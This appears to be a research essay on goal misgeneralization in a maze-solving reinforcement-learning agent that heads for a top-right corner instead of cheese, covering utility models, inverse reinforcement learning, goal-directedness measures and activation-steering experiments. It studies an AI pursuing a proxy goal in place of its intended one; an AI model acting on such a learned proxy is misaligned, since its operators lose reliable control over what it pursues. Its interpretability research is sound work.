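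This agent switches abruptly at the threshold, whereas Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, two members of the maze team, had the impression that the mouse's choices change fairly smoothly with distance. That difference is only weak evidence against a fixed goal, because the agent's choices would also change smoothly if it chose noisily, with a probability that depends on how much better one option is.

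The discount factor is a bigger problem. Langosco and colleagues used 0.999 in training, which puts the threshold for cheese worth twice the corner at 693 steps. The largest maze has 625 squares, so the mouse would always choose the cheese. To switch at 13.5 steps, it would have to value the cheese only 1.4 percent more than the corner. A trained policy may not behave as though it had the discount factor used in its training, but a proposed value of 0.95 still needs a justification.

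### Cheese near the corner

The discounting model makes two predictions that conflict with the maze results. One is that straight-line distance makes no difference, but the evidence that it does is too weak to justify rejecting the model.

The other prediction concerns where the cheese lies relative to the corner, and here the model does much worse. The mouse took a four-square detour for cheese far along its way to the corner but skipped a two-square detour for cheese near the start. Suppose, for illustration, that in the maze where the mouse took the cheese, the cheese was 4 steps from the fork and the corner was 10, and that in the other maze the cheese was 2 steps away and the corner was 40. The mouse would then have taken cheese that was 6 steps nearer than the corner and skipped cheese that was 38 steps nearer. No choice of $V_c$, $V_k$ and $\gamma$ produces that pattern, because in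 the model a more distant corner is always worth less.

The regressions support the same conclusion. For a given path from the fork to the cheese, cheese farther from the corner usually means the fork is farther from the corner too. Discounting should then make the mouse more likely to get the cheese, but the mouse was less likely to get it, and this was the strongest effect in the data. The model does predict that the mouse is more likely to get the cheese when the fork is far from the top-right region. The coefficient for that distance had the predicted sign, but the team dropped it as an artifact.

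A more careful planner would notice that it doesn't have to give up either target, because visiting the corner doesn't end the episode. It could go to the corner, return to the fork and then eat the cheese. Going to the cheese first is better only if

$$V_c\,\gamma^{d_c}\,(1-\gamma^{2d_k}) > V_k\,\gamma^{d_k}.$$

With the same values as before, this lowers the threshold from 13.5 extra steps to 4.9 when the corner is 10 steps away, but only to 13.2 when the corner is 40 steps away. So the model still predicts that a distant corner favors the cheese, which is the opposite of the observed effect.

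### A utility that includes closeness to the corner

Grietzer and Turner suggested a better candidate, even though they preferred the view that the agent has several tendencies. It makes four assumptions:

- On each turn, the mouse receives value inversely related to its distance from the top right.
- Sharing a square with the cheese adds a constant value.
- The mouse doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game.
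- The mouse discounts delay.

Suppose a square at distance $D$ from the corner is worth $1/(1+D)$ per turn, and cheese adds 0.8. (Grietzer and Turner give no numbers.) A mouse that settles in the corner gets 1 per turn. If it settles on cheese at distance 2, it expects $0.8+0.33=1.13$ per turn, so it should prefer the cheese. On cheese at distance 9 it expects only 0.9, so it should prefer the corner. The same utility function therefore leads to different choices in the two mazes and makes cheese more attractive near the corner, which fits the regressions. Discounting makes path length matter too.

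The assumption that the mouse doesn't know the game ends at the cheese matters because a mouse that knew this would also know that eating the cheese gives up all later value from being near the corner. The assumption is somewhat awkward, since nearly every episode late in training ended at the cheese. It also means that the proposal combines a utility function with a mistaken belief about how the game ends.

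In this model, a single discount factor may not explain both why the mouse skips nearby cheese for a distant corner and why longer paths to the cheese put it off. The cheese worth 0.9 per turn is 2 steps from the fork, and the corner is 40 steps away. If we ignore what the mouse collects on the way, a factor of 0.95 reduces the corner's value from 1 to 0.13 and the cheese's only to 0.81, so the mouse goes to the cheese. A factor of 0.999 gives 0.96 for the corner and 0.90 for the cheese, so the mouse skips the cheese. But at 0.999, thirty extra steps to the cheese reduce its value by only 3 percent, which may be too little to explain why longer paths reliably put the mouse off in the hand-edited mazes. An intermediate factor might work, or the mouse might be very sensitive to small differences in value.

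Only fitting a model to the data would settle whether one fixed goal could produce the agent's choices. Grietzer and Turner didn't attempt this, and no one reported a test in the published discussion of their analysis. They were "somewhat skeptical" that single-goal models would fit the data but thought the models deserved a fair test. They also suspected that a utility function that predicted well would have to include straight-line distances in several complicated ways. If so, describing the agent as having several tendencies might be shorter and more natural, even if the utility function was technically correct.

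### Why some goal always fits

Some utility function will always fit an agent's behavior if there is no limit on how complicated the function can be. This is a familiar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. Amin and Singh distinguish several reasons why the answer isn't unique. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one under study. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which actions are best. Neither ambiguity ever goes away, but the second is harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. Finally, two rewards that differ in more than scale or a constant may still make the same actions best in the mazes tested so far.

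More experiments can remove the last kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can freely rearrange the environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. Their method first finds the agent's best and worst squares by offering choices between pairs. It then offers each remaining square against a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. The problem is harder when the experimenter can change only the walls, but using several mazes still helps. In simulations on a 10×10 grid, where the largest reward was 10, the worst error averaged more than 5 even for the best method that used a single maze.

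These results require an agent that behaves optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without that assumption, observation can't determine the reward at all. The paper divides a policy into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Any reward is compatible with any policy if the planner is strange enough. The same mouse could like cheese and plan well, or hate cheese and always choose the worst action by its own preferences. Watching it in more mazes doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same moves.

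Preferring the simplest description doesn't solve this either. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate descriptions of any policy. In the first, the reward is always zero and the planner just follows the policy. In the second, the reward is 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner greedily maximizes it. The third reverses both, so the policy's action gets a reward of -1 and the planner greedily minimizes reward. Each needs little more information than the policy itself, so all three are about as simple as an exact description can be. Their argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has precisely defined, but it would be odd to choose an unusual language just to conclude that the mouse loves cheese.

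The degenerate descriptions of the maze agent reproduce its policy exactly, so they contain all the information in a network with 3.5 million parameters. A researcher who asks whether the agent has one goal usually wants a much smaller, approximate description. Grietzer and Turner similarly consider it clear that no reasonable utility function describes the agent perfectly, and say that the issue is which description is the best systematic approximation.

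A researcher can test whether one fixed goal explains the mouse's choices by fitting a utility function on some mazes and scoring the probabilities it assigns to the choices in others. The function can depend on where the mouse, the cheese and the corner are, but not directly on the mouse's own actions. Its score can then be compared with that of the three-feature regression, which has four fitted numbers. If a utility function with no more fitted numbers did better on the same unseen mazes, the case for several tendencies would be much weaker. That result wouldn't prove that the network contains that utility function, because a different reward with a different planner could make identical predictions.

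### Turning back along a path

If the experimenter records only the choice at the decision square in each maze, a mouse whose priorities change as it walks can look the same as a mouse with a complicated but constant goal. Grietzer and Turner suspected that the mouse's priorities do depend on its location, and they note that testing this requires observing more than one step in the same maze.

Mini and colleagues drew arrows showing what the mouse would do on every square, which makes it easy to check for preference reversals. In a reversal, the mouse at the fork would prefer the corner, take a few steps toward it, and then prefer to go back for the cheese.

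With fixed values and ordinary discounting, this should never happen in a maze without loops. Each step past the fork toward the corner brings the corner one step nearer and takes the cheese one step farther away, so if the corner was the better choice at the fork, it is even better afterwards. Steps before the fork don't change which target is better, because they bring both nearer by the same amount and so multiply both values by the same factor.

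A more general version of the test doesn't depend on the values of the cheese and the corner. If the arrows on two neighboring squares point at each other, the mouse steps back and forth between them. No fixed reward for being on particular squares could make this better than staying on the more rewarding of the two, which the mouse can also do. Some of the places where the mouse stops short of the corner may have such arrows, which would be easy to check. Because the policy is noisy, the experimenter should compare move probabilities, not individual runs.

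Some forms of discounting can reverse an agent's preference while its values stay fixed, so a reversal wouldn't necessarily show that the mouse's values had changed. Suppose an agent divides the value of a target by one plus its distance. If the cheese is worth 1 and is 2 steps away, and the corner is worth 2 and is 6 steps away, the agent prefers the cheese, by 0.33 to 0.29. Ten steps earlier, it would have preferred the corner, by 0.12 to 0.08. But it can act on that earlier preference only if something, such as a one-way door, forces it to commit before the fork. After choosing the corner, it wouldn't turn back, because the corner keeps getting nearer. Turning back is therefore harder to explain with a single goal than a reversal before the fork.

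The best test is a maze where the corridor to the corner bends back and passes close to the cheese, with a wall in between. If the mouse's interest in the cheese depends partly on how close the cheese looks, the mouse should hesitate there.

### Models with several goals

The additive model described earlier lets the strength of each tendency depend on the situation. The agent might instead pursue one goal at a time and occasionally switch, with a hidden state determining which goal is active. Some versions of inverse reinforcement learning try to infer several such goals, called "intentions" in the field, from behavior.

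The simplest version assigns one goal to each run. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a problem in which each recorded path comes from the optimal policy for one of several reward functions. The paths are unlabeled, and the task is to find how many functions there are and what they are. This version doesn't suit the maze agent very well, because the agent may head toward the cheese on some squares of a maze and away from it on others.

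Other versions allow the goal to change during a run. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to another goal depends only on the current one. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each goal was at each moment, given the current reward estimates, and improving each goal's reward estimate using the moments that probably belong to that goal.

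The idea draws heavily on neuroscience. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes models in which each hidden state has its own rule for weighing what the animal sees against its recent choices and rewards. When neuroscientists fitted such a model to data from mice that had to judge a visual stimulus, the mice seemed to alternate between an engaged state, in which they mostly followed the stimulus, and biased states, in which they favored one side. A state typically lasted tens to hundreds of trials. Many of the errors that had looked like random lapses of attention came in stretches when the animal was in a biased state, a pattern that a count of right and wrong answers would not show.

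Zhu and colleagues compared their method, which models behavior as sudden switches between goals, with an earlier model in which the weights on several goals drift smoothly. Their method predicted behavior better, both in a small simulated grid and for mice in a labyrinth with 127 junctions and endpoints, and they concluded that the animals' intentions change in steps. This conclusion is a little too strong, because in the simulation their method also predicted better when both models had only one goal. At least some of its advantage therefore came from a better way of estimating rewards rather than from switching.

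In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker replaced the Markov chain with a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step and so can represent switches that depend on accumulated experience. In one simulation, each collision with a barrier made an agent 15 percentage points more likely to abandon its target, up to a maximum of 90. The recurrent model predicted the agent's behavior slightly better than a Markov chain, which cannot count collisions.

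The same team then used recordings of ten thirsty mice, which had spent seven hours in the dark labyrinth and could drink at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, the model recovered reward maps that the researchers labeled water, home and exploration. On unseen data it reached a log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier switching model. If those are averages per step, as their size suggests, the model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52 percent, up from about 48 percent for the earlier model. Some of that gain may not be real prediction, because the network that chooses the intention receives the mouse's current move as part of its input. Unless the scoring withheld that move, the model's input included the move it was predicting.

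Sheng and colleagues suggest that their results show discrete goal switching in "both biological and artificial agents". Their artificial example is a robot arm that people operated by remote control, so the intentions to approach, grasp and carry an object were presumably the operators'. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a trained network switches goals.

The maze agent has no memory, so it can't have a persistent hidden state. Whatever selects its goal must be visible in the current picture. A hidden-state model might still summarize its runs conveniently, because a mouse that has entered the corridor to the corner usually keeps going, but the model would give the wrong cause. For agents with memory, a hidden state is a serious possibility.

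### Four follow-up tests

The models predict different results when an experiment changes one thing at a time. In this table, the fixed utility is the discounting model with values for the cheese and the corner, and the hidden state depends on the agent's history, not the layout.

| Test | One fixed utility | Tendencies that vary with the situation | Persistent hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese closer in a straight line, with all path lengths unchanged | No change | More cheese, if the cheese tendency responds to how close the cheese looks | No change |
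| Lengthen only the path from the fork to the corner | More cheese | More cheese, if the corner tendency weakens with path length | No change |
| Put the mouse partway along the route to the corner, just across a wall from the cheese | Continues to the corner, if it preferred the corner at the fork | May turn back at that point | Usually continues, but turns back on some runs and at no particular place |
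| Start the mouse on different squares and compare its choices at the same fork | Same probabilities | Same probabilities | Probabilities can differ, because the state carries over |

The column for varying tendencies contains the most conditions, so almost any single result would fit that model. The fixed-utility model makes predictions that are easier to prove wrong, so if the agent behaved as that model predicts in all four tests, that would be a good reason to prefer it. For a fair comparison, supporters of the varying-tendencies model would need to fit the strength of each tendency on one set of mazes, then write down the predicted size of each effect before running the tests.

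Grietzer and Turner's alternative utility, which assigns value to being close to the corner, is harder to distinguish from a mixture because both can explain why the mouse prefers cheese near the corner. The best test is the one in which the mouse passes behind the cheese. The alternative utility is still a fixed function of the mouse's position, so it gives the mouse no reason to turn back.

### Measuring how goal-directed a mixed policy is

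Some researchers measure how well any goal explains an agent's behavior, rather than asking which goal it has. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of explanation for an object's path through a small grid with four colored balloons. An "agent" explanation assumes that the object is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. A "device" explanation assumes that it only reacts to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities as the object moves.

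One path first seems to lead to the magenta balloon, then turns away and ends at the green one. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of this path under each explanation, where a lower number means a better fit.

| Explanation | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Agent that can switch goals | 30.3 |
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent with one goal throughout | 92.1 |

If agents can have only one goal, the odds favor the device explanation by about a trillion to one, but if they can switch goals, the odds favor the agent explanation by an even larger ratio. So a mixed path can look mechanical simply because none of the explanations considered allows an agent to switch goals.

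The method penalizes switching goals. At time $t$ it gives a switch a probability of $1/(t+1)$, divided among the possible new goals. With four goals, a switch at step 20 makes the path about 84 times less probable, so an object that changes direction constantly will stop looking like an agent. The maze agent would probably still pass easily as an agent, because most of its runs go to one target without an obvious change of direction. But individually, some runs would look like a cheese-seeker's and others like a corner-seeker's, and only a comparison across mazes would show that they came from the same policy.

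MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score that handles this more directly. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the extent to which a goal improves predictions of the agent's actions compared with guessing at random. For a given utility function $U$, the researchers construct a family of policies $\pi_\beta$. Each is as random as possible for the utility it achieves, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it favors better actions. They then find the member of the family that best predicts the real policy $\pi$. For a single decision among $n$ actions,

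$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ln \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big]+\ln n .$$

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, its MEG score is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If it does so 80 percent of the time, the score falls to 0.19, and if it moves at random, the score is zero. Unlike the measure of goal-directedness described in the previous section, MEG does not account for what the agent is able to do.

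Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese when it is nearby, which happens in 70 percent of mazes, and always goes to the corner in the rest. If the utility function can depend only on which target the mouse reaches, the best prediction is a 70 percent chance of cheese in every maze, and MEG is only 0.08. A mouse that chooses at random with those odds gets the same score. But MacDermott and colleagues also allow the utility to depend on features of the situation. If it can depend on whether the cheese is nearby, the utility "cheese when near, corner when far" predicts every choice the first mouse makes, and that mouse's score rises to 0.69, while the random mouse's score stays at 0.08. The size of the increase therefore measures how much of the mixture depends on that feature.

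On this measure, a policy that looks mixed can be perfectly goal-directed toward a more complicated goal. The researcher's choice of variables determines which description applies. Adding variables never lowers the best score, and if they include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues avoid that trivial result by leaving actions out, and mention penalizing complicated utilities as another solution. For the maze agent, one could also require the added variables to improve predictions in new mazes.

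The best-fitting goal can also be narrower than the one the agent was built to pursue. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area of a grid from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because doing well was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for the best-fitting utility, which they used a neural network to find, stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a utility that valued only those squares explained its behavior better than the true reward did.

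The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters during the test. The near-and-far mouse would get the maximum score for "get the cheese" if it were tested only in mazes with nearby cheese, and the maximum for "reach the corner" if it were tested only in mazes with distant cheese.

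## Whether the network contains separate machinery for each target

Watching the mouse may never show whether its network has separate circuits for the cheese and the corner or a single planner that handles both. But an experimenter can also change the network's activations while it runs. If one edit stopped the mouse from seeking the cheese but not the corner, and another did the reverse, that would be good evidence of separate circuits.

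The maze agent's network is convenient to edit because its convolutional layers preserve the layout of the picture. Each layer produces a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that one filter computes across the picture. Mini and colleagues focused on a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all.

### Channels that track the cheese

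When the team moved the cheese around a maze, a patch of positive activations moved with it in eleven of the 128 channels. Grietzer found the clearest of these, channel 55. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese and had no other visible effect.

A channel can track the cheese without influencing the mouse much, so the team also tested how the eleven channels affect the mouse's behavior. They ran the network on a second maze and copied those channels' activations into a run on the first maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, the copied values should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and the mouse should act as though the cheese had moved when it is in different places.

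In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that copying these channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The cheese's position is a large part of what these channels contribute, but the 11 percent suggests that they carry something else too. The 40 percent is harder to judge, because even moving the real cheese would often leave the best first move unchanged.

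A second measure gave a weaker result. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, then repeated the procedure with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Average change, cheese in the same place | Average change, cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

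Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position changed. But about 70 percent of their effect remained when its position stayed the same, more than the team expected. The average may understate the channels' importance, because most squares lie in corridors where the right move is obvious, and averaging over them hides a large change at one fork. The team may also have picked channels that are unusually influential in general.

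### Redirecting the mouse

Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese. In one experiment, the team set a single activation in that channel to 5.5 at a place they chose, and the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

This worked best near the path from the start to the top-right corner and less well farther from it. To measure the effect, the team removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and computed the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the path to it. In 13×13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Control was only partial in both cases. At 0.695, the mouse has less than a 3 percent chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong step, although it can often recover from one.

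Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese that the team didn't find.

When the team copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, as it often does when real cheese is far from the top right. The single-activation edit also failed in some places, even with a value about nine times the normal one. A faint signal in channel 55 is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason the mouse neglects distant cheese. Something later in the network must make less use of the signal when it comes from certain places.

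### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also edited all 32,768 activations at once. Let $h(m,c,p)$ be the layer's activations in maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $p$. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is on its starting square $p_0$:

$$v = h(m,c,p_0) - h(m,\varnothing,p_0),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the maze has no cheese. The team subtracted $v$ from the activations at every step of the run. On the starting square, this gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the mouse must act as though there were none. Elsewhere in the maze the subtraction isn't exact, and its effect is an empirical question.

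Over 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the probability of stepping toward the corner rose. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the shift wasn't just the result of disturbing the network.

If the vector represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more. It had almost no effect, even though the original probability was below 0.81 in half of the mazes and had room to rise. Grietzer suggested instead that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place. If so, adding it would have little effect because the network already detects the cheese there.

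If Grietzer's explanation is right, a vector from one maze should work in another where the cheese is in the same place, whatever the walls look like. The team found that it did. It often still worked when the cheese was up to two squares from that place, but usually not when it was farther. In several mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese. In at least one it didn't, so the explanation is only approximately right.

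The corner is harder to study this way because an experimenter can't remove it. The team instead altered a maze's walls to open a path to the top-right square, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The formula in the paper's main text has the opposite order and includes cheese in only one of the mazes, but an appendix gives this order, which fits the results better.) Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. In one maze where it normally settles far down the right-hand side, it went all the way to the top. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to head for the corner, which surprised the team.

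The cheese vector works only when subtracted, and the top-right vector works only when added. A simple explanation is that both vectors change what the network detects in the maze, not how much the mouse is drawn to what it detects. The maze already contains cheese, so subtracting the cheese vector stops the network from detecting it, while adding the vector supplies nothing new. The maze has no open path to the extreme corner, so adding the top-right vector makes the network detect one, while subtracting the vector has nothing to remove. The team hypothesized that the network tracks the priority of going to the top right and that the vector raises this priority, but then subtracting the vector should have lowered it.

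The team then used both edits together, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. Mini and colleagues had not expected the edits to combine so well. The result is consistent with separate circuits for the two targets, but it has other possible causes. Halfway through the network, information has traveled only a limited distance across the picture. A pixel in the corner can affect 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and one in the middle can affect about 100. When the cheese is far from the top right, the two vectors therefore change mostly different activations, even if a single planner uses all of them later.

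The decision square is also a poor place to look for interference, because subtracting the cheese vector already lowers the probability of heading for the cheese to 3 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that adding the top-right vector alone lowered it from 81 to 60 percent. Under the additive model, both edits together should lower it to about 1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from 3 percent. Mazes where the cheese vector has a weaker effect would provide a better test.

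### A belief or a motive

Mini and colleagues describe the cheese-tracking channels as part of the circuits for a goal. A reader of the team's first results asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. A person who wants coffee will walk to the wrong room if someone lies about where it is, but the lie changes only the person's belief, not the desire for coffee.

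Turner replied that a "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place that depends on where the cheese is. A motivation has to be made of simpler operations that aren't motivations themselves, and on this view channel 55 can be one of them. Grietzer added that the channels aren't interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to steer the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore start a slightly different computation that favors cheese under slightly different conditions.

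Turner's definition is reasonable, but it makes the finding less useful for choosing between the readings. A network with a single planner would also contain a part that attracts the mouse to the cheese, so it too would have a cheese-seeking motivation by this definition. Grietzer's point is more relevant, though the evidence for it is mostly informal. A planner with one map of the maze would have no obvious need for several cheese signals that act under different conditions.

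Information spreads only gradually through the network, which is another reason to call the channels a belief. In a large maze, the activations around the cheese can't yet depend on walls at the other end of the picture, so they can't reflect a comparison between the routes to the cheese and the corner. Later layers have to make that comparison, and the team wrote that it did not yet deeply understand how those layers use the channels.

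Unlike any of the team's edits, an edit to a motive should make the mouse accept longer detours for cheese wherever the cheese is, without making it go to places that have none. An experimenter who can decode the mouse's beliefs could also check whether its moves make sense given those beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this approach with a language model that navigates a grid.

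Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behavior nor internal states allow an objective measurement of goal-directedness. An experiment can still answer a narrower question without a general theory of goals: whether an edit to the network changes how strongly the agent pursues one target without affecting the other.

### Signals for directions

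*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* studied the same network, starting from its last convolutional layer. It compared the layer's channel activations in two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The largest difference was in channel 121, whose activations had a high sum when the mouse should go up. Channel 73 does the same for going right, and several other channels seem to favor one or two directions.

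The study then looked at decision squares in 25×25 mazes where the sum for channel 121 was above 30. When the cheese was in its training region, the way to the cheese led up at 99.5 percent of these squares, and the mouse's most probable move was almost always up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the way to the cheese led up at 39 percent of these squares and the way to the corner led up at the other 61 percent, but the most probable move was still up at 95 percent of these squares.

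High values in channel 121 therefore go with moving up, whichever target is in that direction. The farther the cheese was from the corner, the less often the channel pointed toward it, which is consistent with the behavioral regressions.

The study tested whether the channel causes the movement by setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse's success rate rose from 40 to 52 percent. In 15.7 percent of mazes, it found the cheese only with the channel set to zero, and in 3.5 percent, only with the channel left alone. That difference is far too large to be chance.

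The edit may not have weakened a goal of reaching the top-right corner, though. A mouse that starts in the bottom left rarely has to go up to reach the bottom right, so suppressing upward moves should help it get there, whatever produces those moves. A useful control would put the cheese in the top left. If channel 121 belonged to machinery for the top-right corner, setting it to zero should help the mouse reach the cheese there too, but if the channel just moves the mouse up, setting it to zero should make the cheese harder to reach.

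The study proposes that many components each push for an action, and the final layers add up these pushes to determine where the mouse goes. Turner commented that this was basically shard theory, and the author agreed. But according to the same hypothesis, a single component sometimes pushes toward the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. The components correspond to directions, so they aren't separate machinery for each target.

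That doesn't rule out separate machinery for each target earlier in the network. Any network that controls this mouse must turn its computations into the same few moves, so circuits for the cheese and the corner could both feed channel 121. They would have to connect to it between the layer that Mini and colleagues edited and the last convolutional layer, and neither study traced the connections between those layers.

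The author guesses that the mouse learned to go to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese, and kept some of the older habit. Recording the activations at different stages of training could test this.

### One mechanism for four targets

An agent can pursue several targets without a separate mechanism for each. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a smaller network of the same general type. The network plays a maze game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem.

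The study put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations along the same path. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels, although the author had expected to find channels dedicated to particular objects, like the cheese channels. Along the path, a channel's activations for one object closely tracked its activations for another, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the later convolutional layers.

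The activation level seems to help determine which object the agent pursues. In a maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, the agent took the blue key first in 93 percent of runs. After the author added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first in 94 percent. Lowering every activation by 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52 percent, and it could still find its way around. The author suggests that strongly negative activations mark regions the agent has yet to visit and rise toward zero as it collects the objects there. Raising all of them would make the game appear to be at a later stage, when a different object comes next.

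These offsets push the activations outside their usual range, so the agent may not normally choose its targets this way. However, setting the activations of three arms to zero, which is within the usual range, reliably sent the agent into the remaining arm. The results come mostly from one version of one network. In its training, the keys always came in the same order, so a single signal for the current target was enough, while the maze agent's training never required it to switch between cheese and the corner.

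### Planning in Sokoban

More recent work has found plans inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. The networks are recurrent and run several rounds of computation before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, several at a time, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They also became more accurate when the agent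 had extra time before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long solution and changed the activations so that the agent would plan the long one. This worked in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, when the choice was between paths for the agent, and in 56 to 81 percent when it was between paths for a box. Edits in random directions succeeded much less often.

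Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Certain channels directly represent future moves in a given direction. Learned filters extend a path one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles travel back along a path and erase it. When a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. They found the same main features in four other networks they trained independently.

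In both studies the network has one planner, which uses the same machinery for every box and every marked square. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that searches for ways to achieve a goal. These findings don't make a single planner likely in the maze agent, because the Sokoban agents had only one kind of target and the researchers didn't separate it from a proxy. According to *Searching for Goals*, giving the planner a new target is also infeasible in Sokoban.

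Competition inside a network is not enough to show that it has competing goals. In the Sokoban networks, routes compete and inhibit each other even though they lead to the same kind of target.

The work on Sokoban also suggests why the maze network might fail to trace a long route to the cheese. A Sokoban agent loses 0.1 points for each step, but the activations that represent a plan don't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network finishes connecting it first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make an agent take the longer of two routes. The maze network isn't recurrent, so any search has to fit into one pass through its layers. If it can't connect a long route to the cheese in that pass, the mouse might go up and right out of habit.

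### Findings that would favor each reading

Two edits with opposite effects would be strong evidence that the tendencies are separate. One would stop the mouse from going to the top right in mazes without cheese but leave it able to reach cheese in any direction. The other would stop it from seeking cheese but leave its tendency to go to the top right. Each edit would have to work in new mazes with different layouts, since an edit that works only for cheese in one place may just hide the cheese from the network. Subtracting the cheese vector comes closest to the second edit, but it depends on the cheese's position, and nobody has found a similar edit for the corner.

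If the mouse had a single unlisted goal, the network should contain a shared signal that marks its destination, whether that is the cheese, the corner or one of the odd places where it stops. Moving this signal should redirect the mouse equally well in all three cases. But a shared signal alone wouldn't show that the mouse has a single goal, because several tendencies could compete to set it. The values that determine the destination would also have to stay the same as the mouse moves through the maze.

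If the mouse misses the cheese because it can't find the way, the network should detect the cheese but fail to trace a route to it. The cheese-tracking channels suggest that the network does detect cheese in places where the mouse ignores it. To test whether route-finding fails, an experimenter could look for filters that extend routes, then strengthen those filters. Taufeeque and colleagues did this with their Sokoban network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards. When they multiplied the strength of its path-extending filters by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level. If a similar change made the maze agent go to distant cheese, without changing its choices in mazes where both routes are short, its earlier failures would look much more like an inability to find the way than a preference for the corner.

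## Whether the mixture fades with more varied training or stronger agents

The maze agent is a small network, and the cheese was always in the same corner of its training mazes. Its mixed behavior might therefore disappear with more varied training or a better learning algorithm, as Max H argued in a comment on Grietzer and Turner's statistical analysis of the agent. Max H predicted that even slightly different training mazes would produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese, and that a stronger algorithm would do much better even with the original mazes. Turner disagreed with both predictions.

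### The DreamerV3 prediction

Max H's example of a stronger algorithm was DreamerV3, which trains one network to model the environment, another to estimate future reward and a third to choose actions. The original agent reached the cheese in 69.1 percent of test mazes. Max H gave DreamerV3, trained on the same mazes, a 50 percent chance of reaching it in more than 90 percent of test mazes and a 20 percent chance of reaching it in more than 99 percent. Turner would have been "somewhat surprised" by the first result and "very surprised" by the second, but gave no numerical odds.

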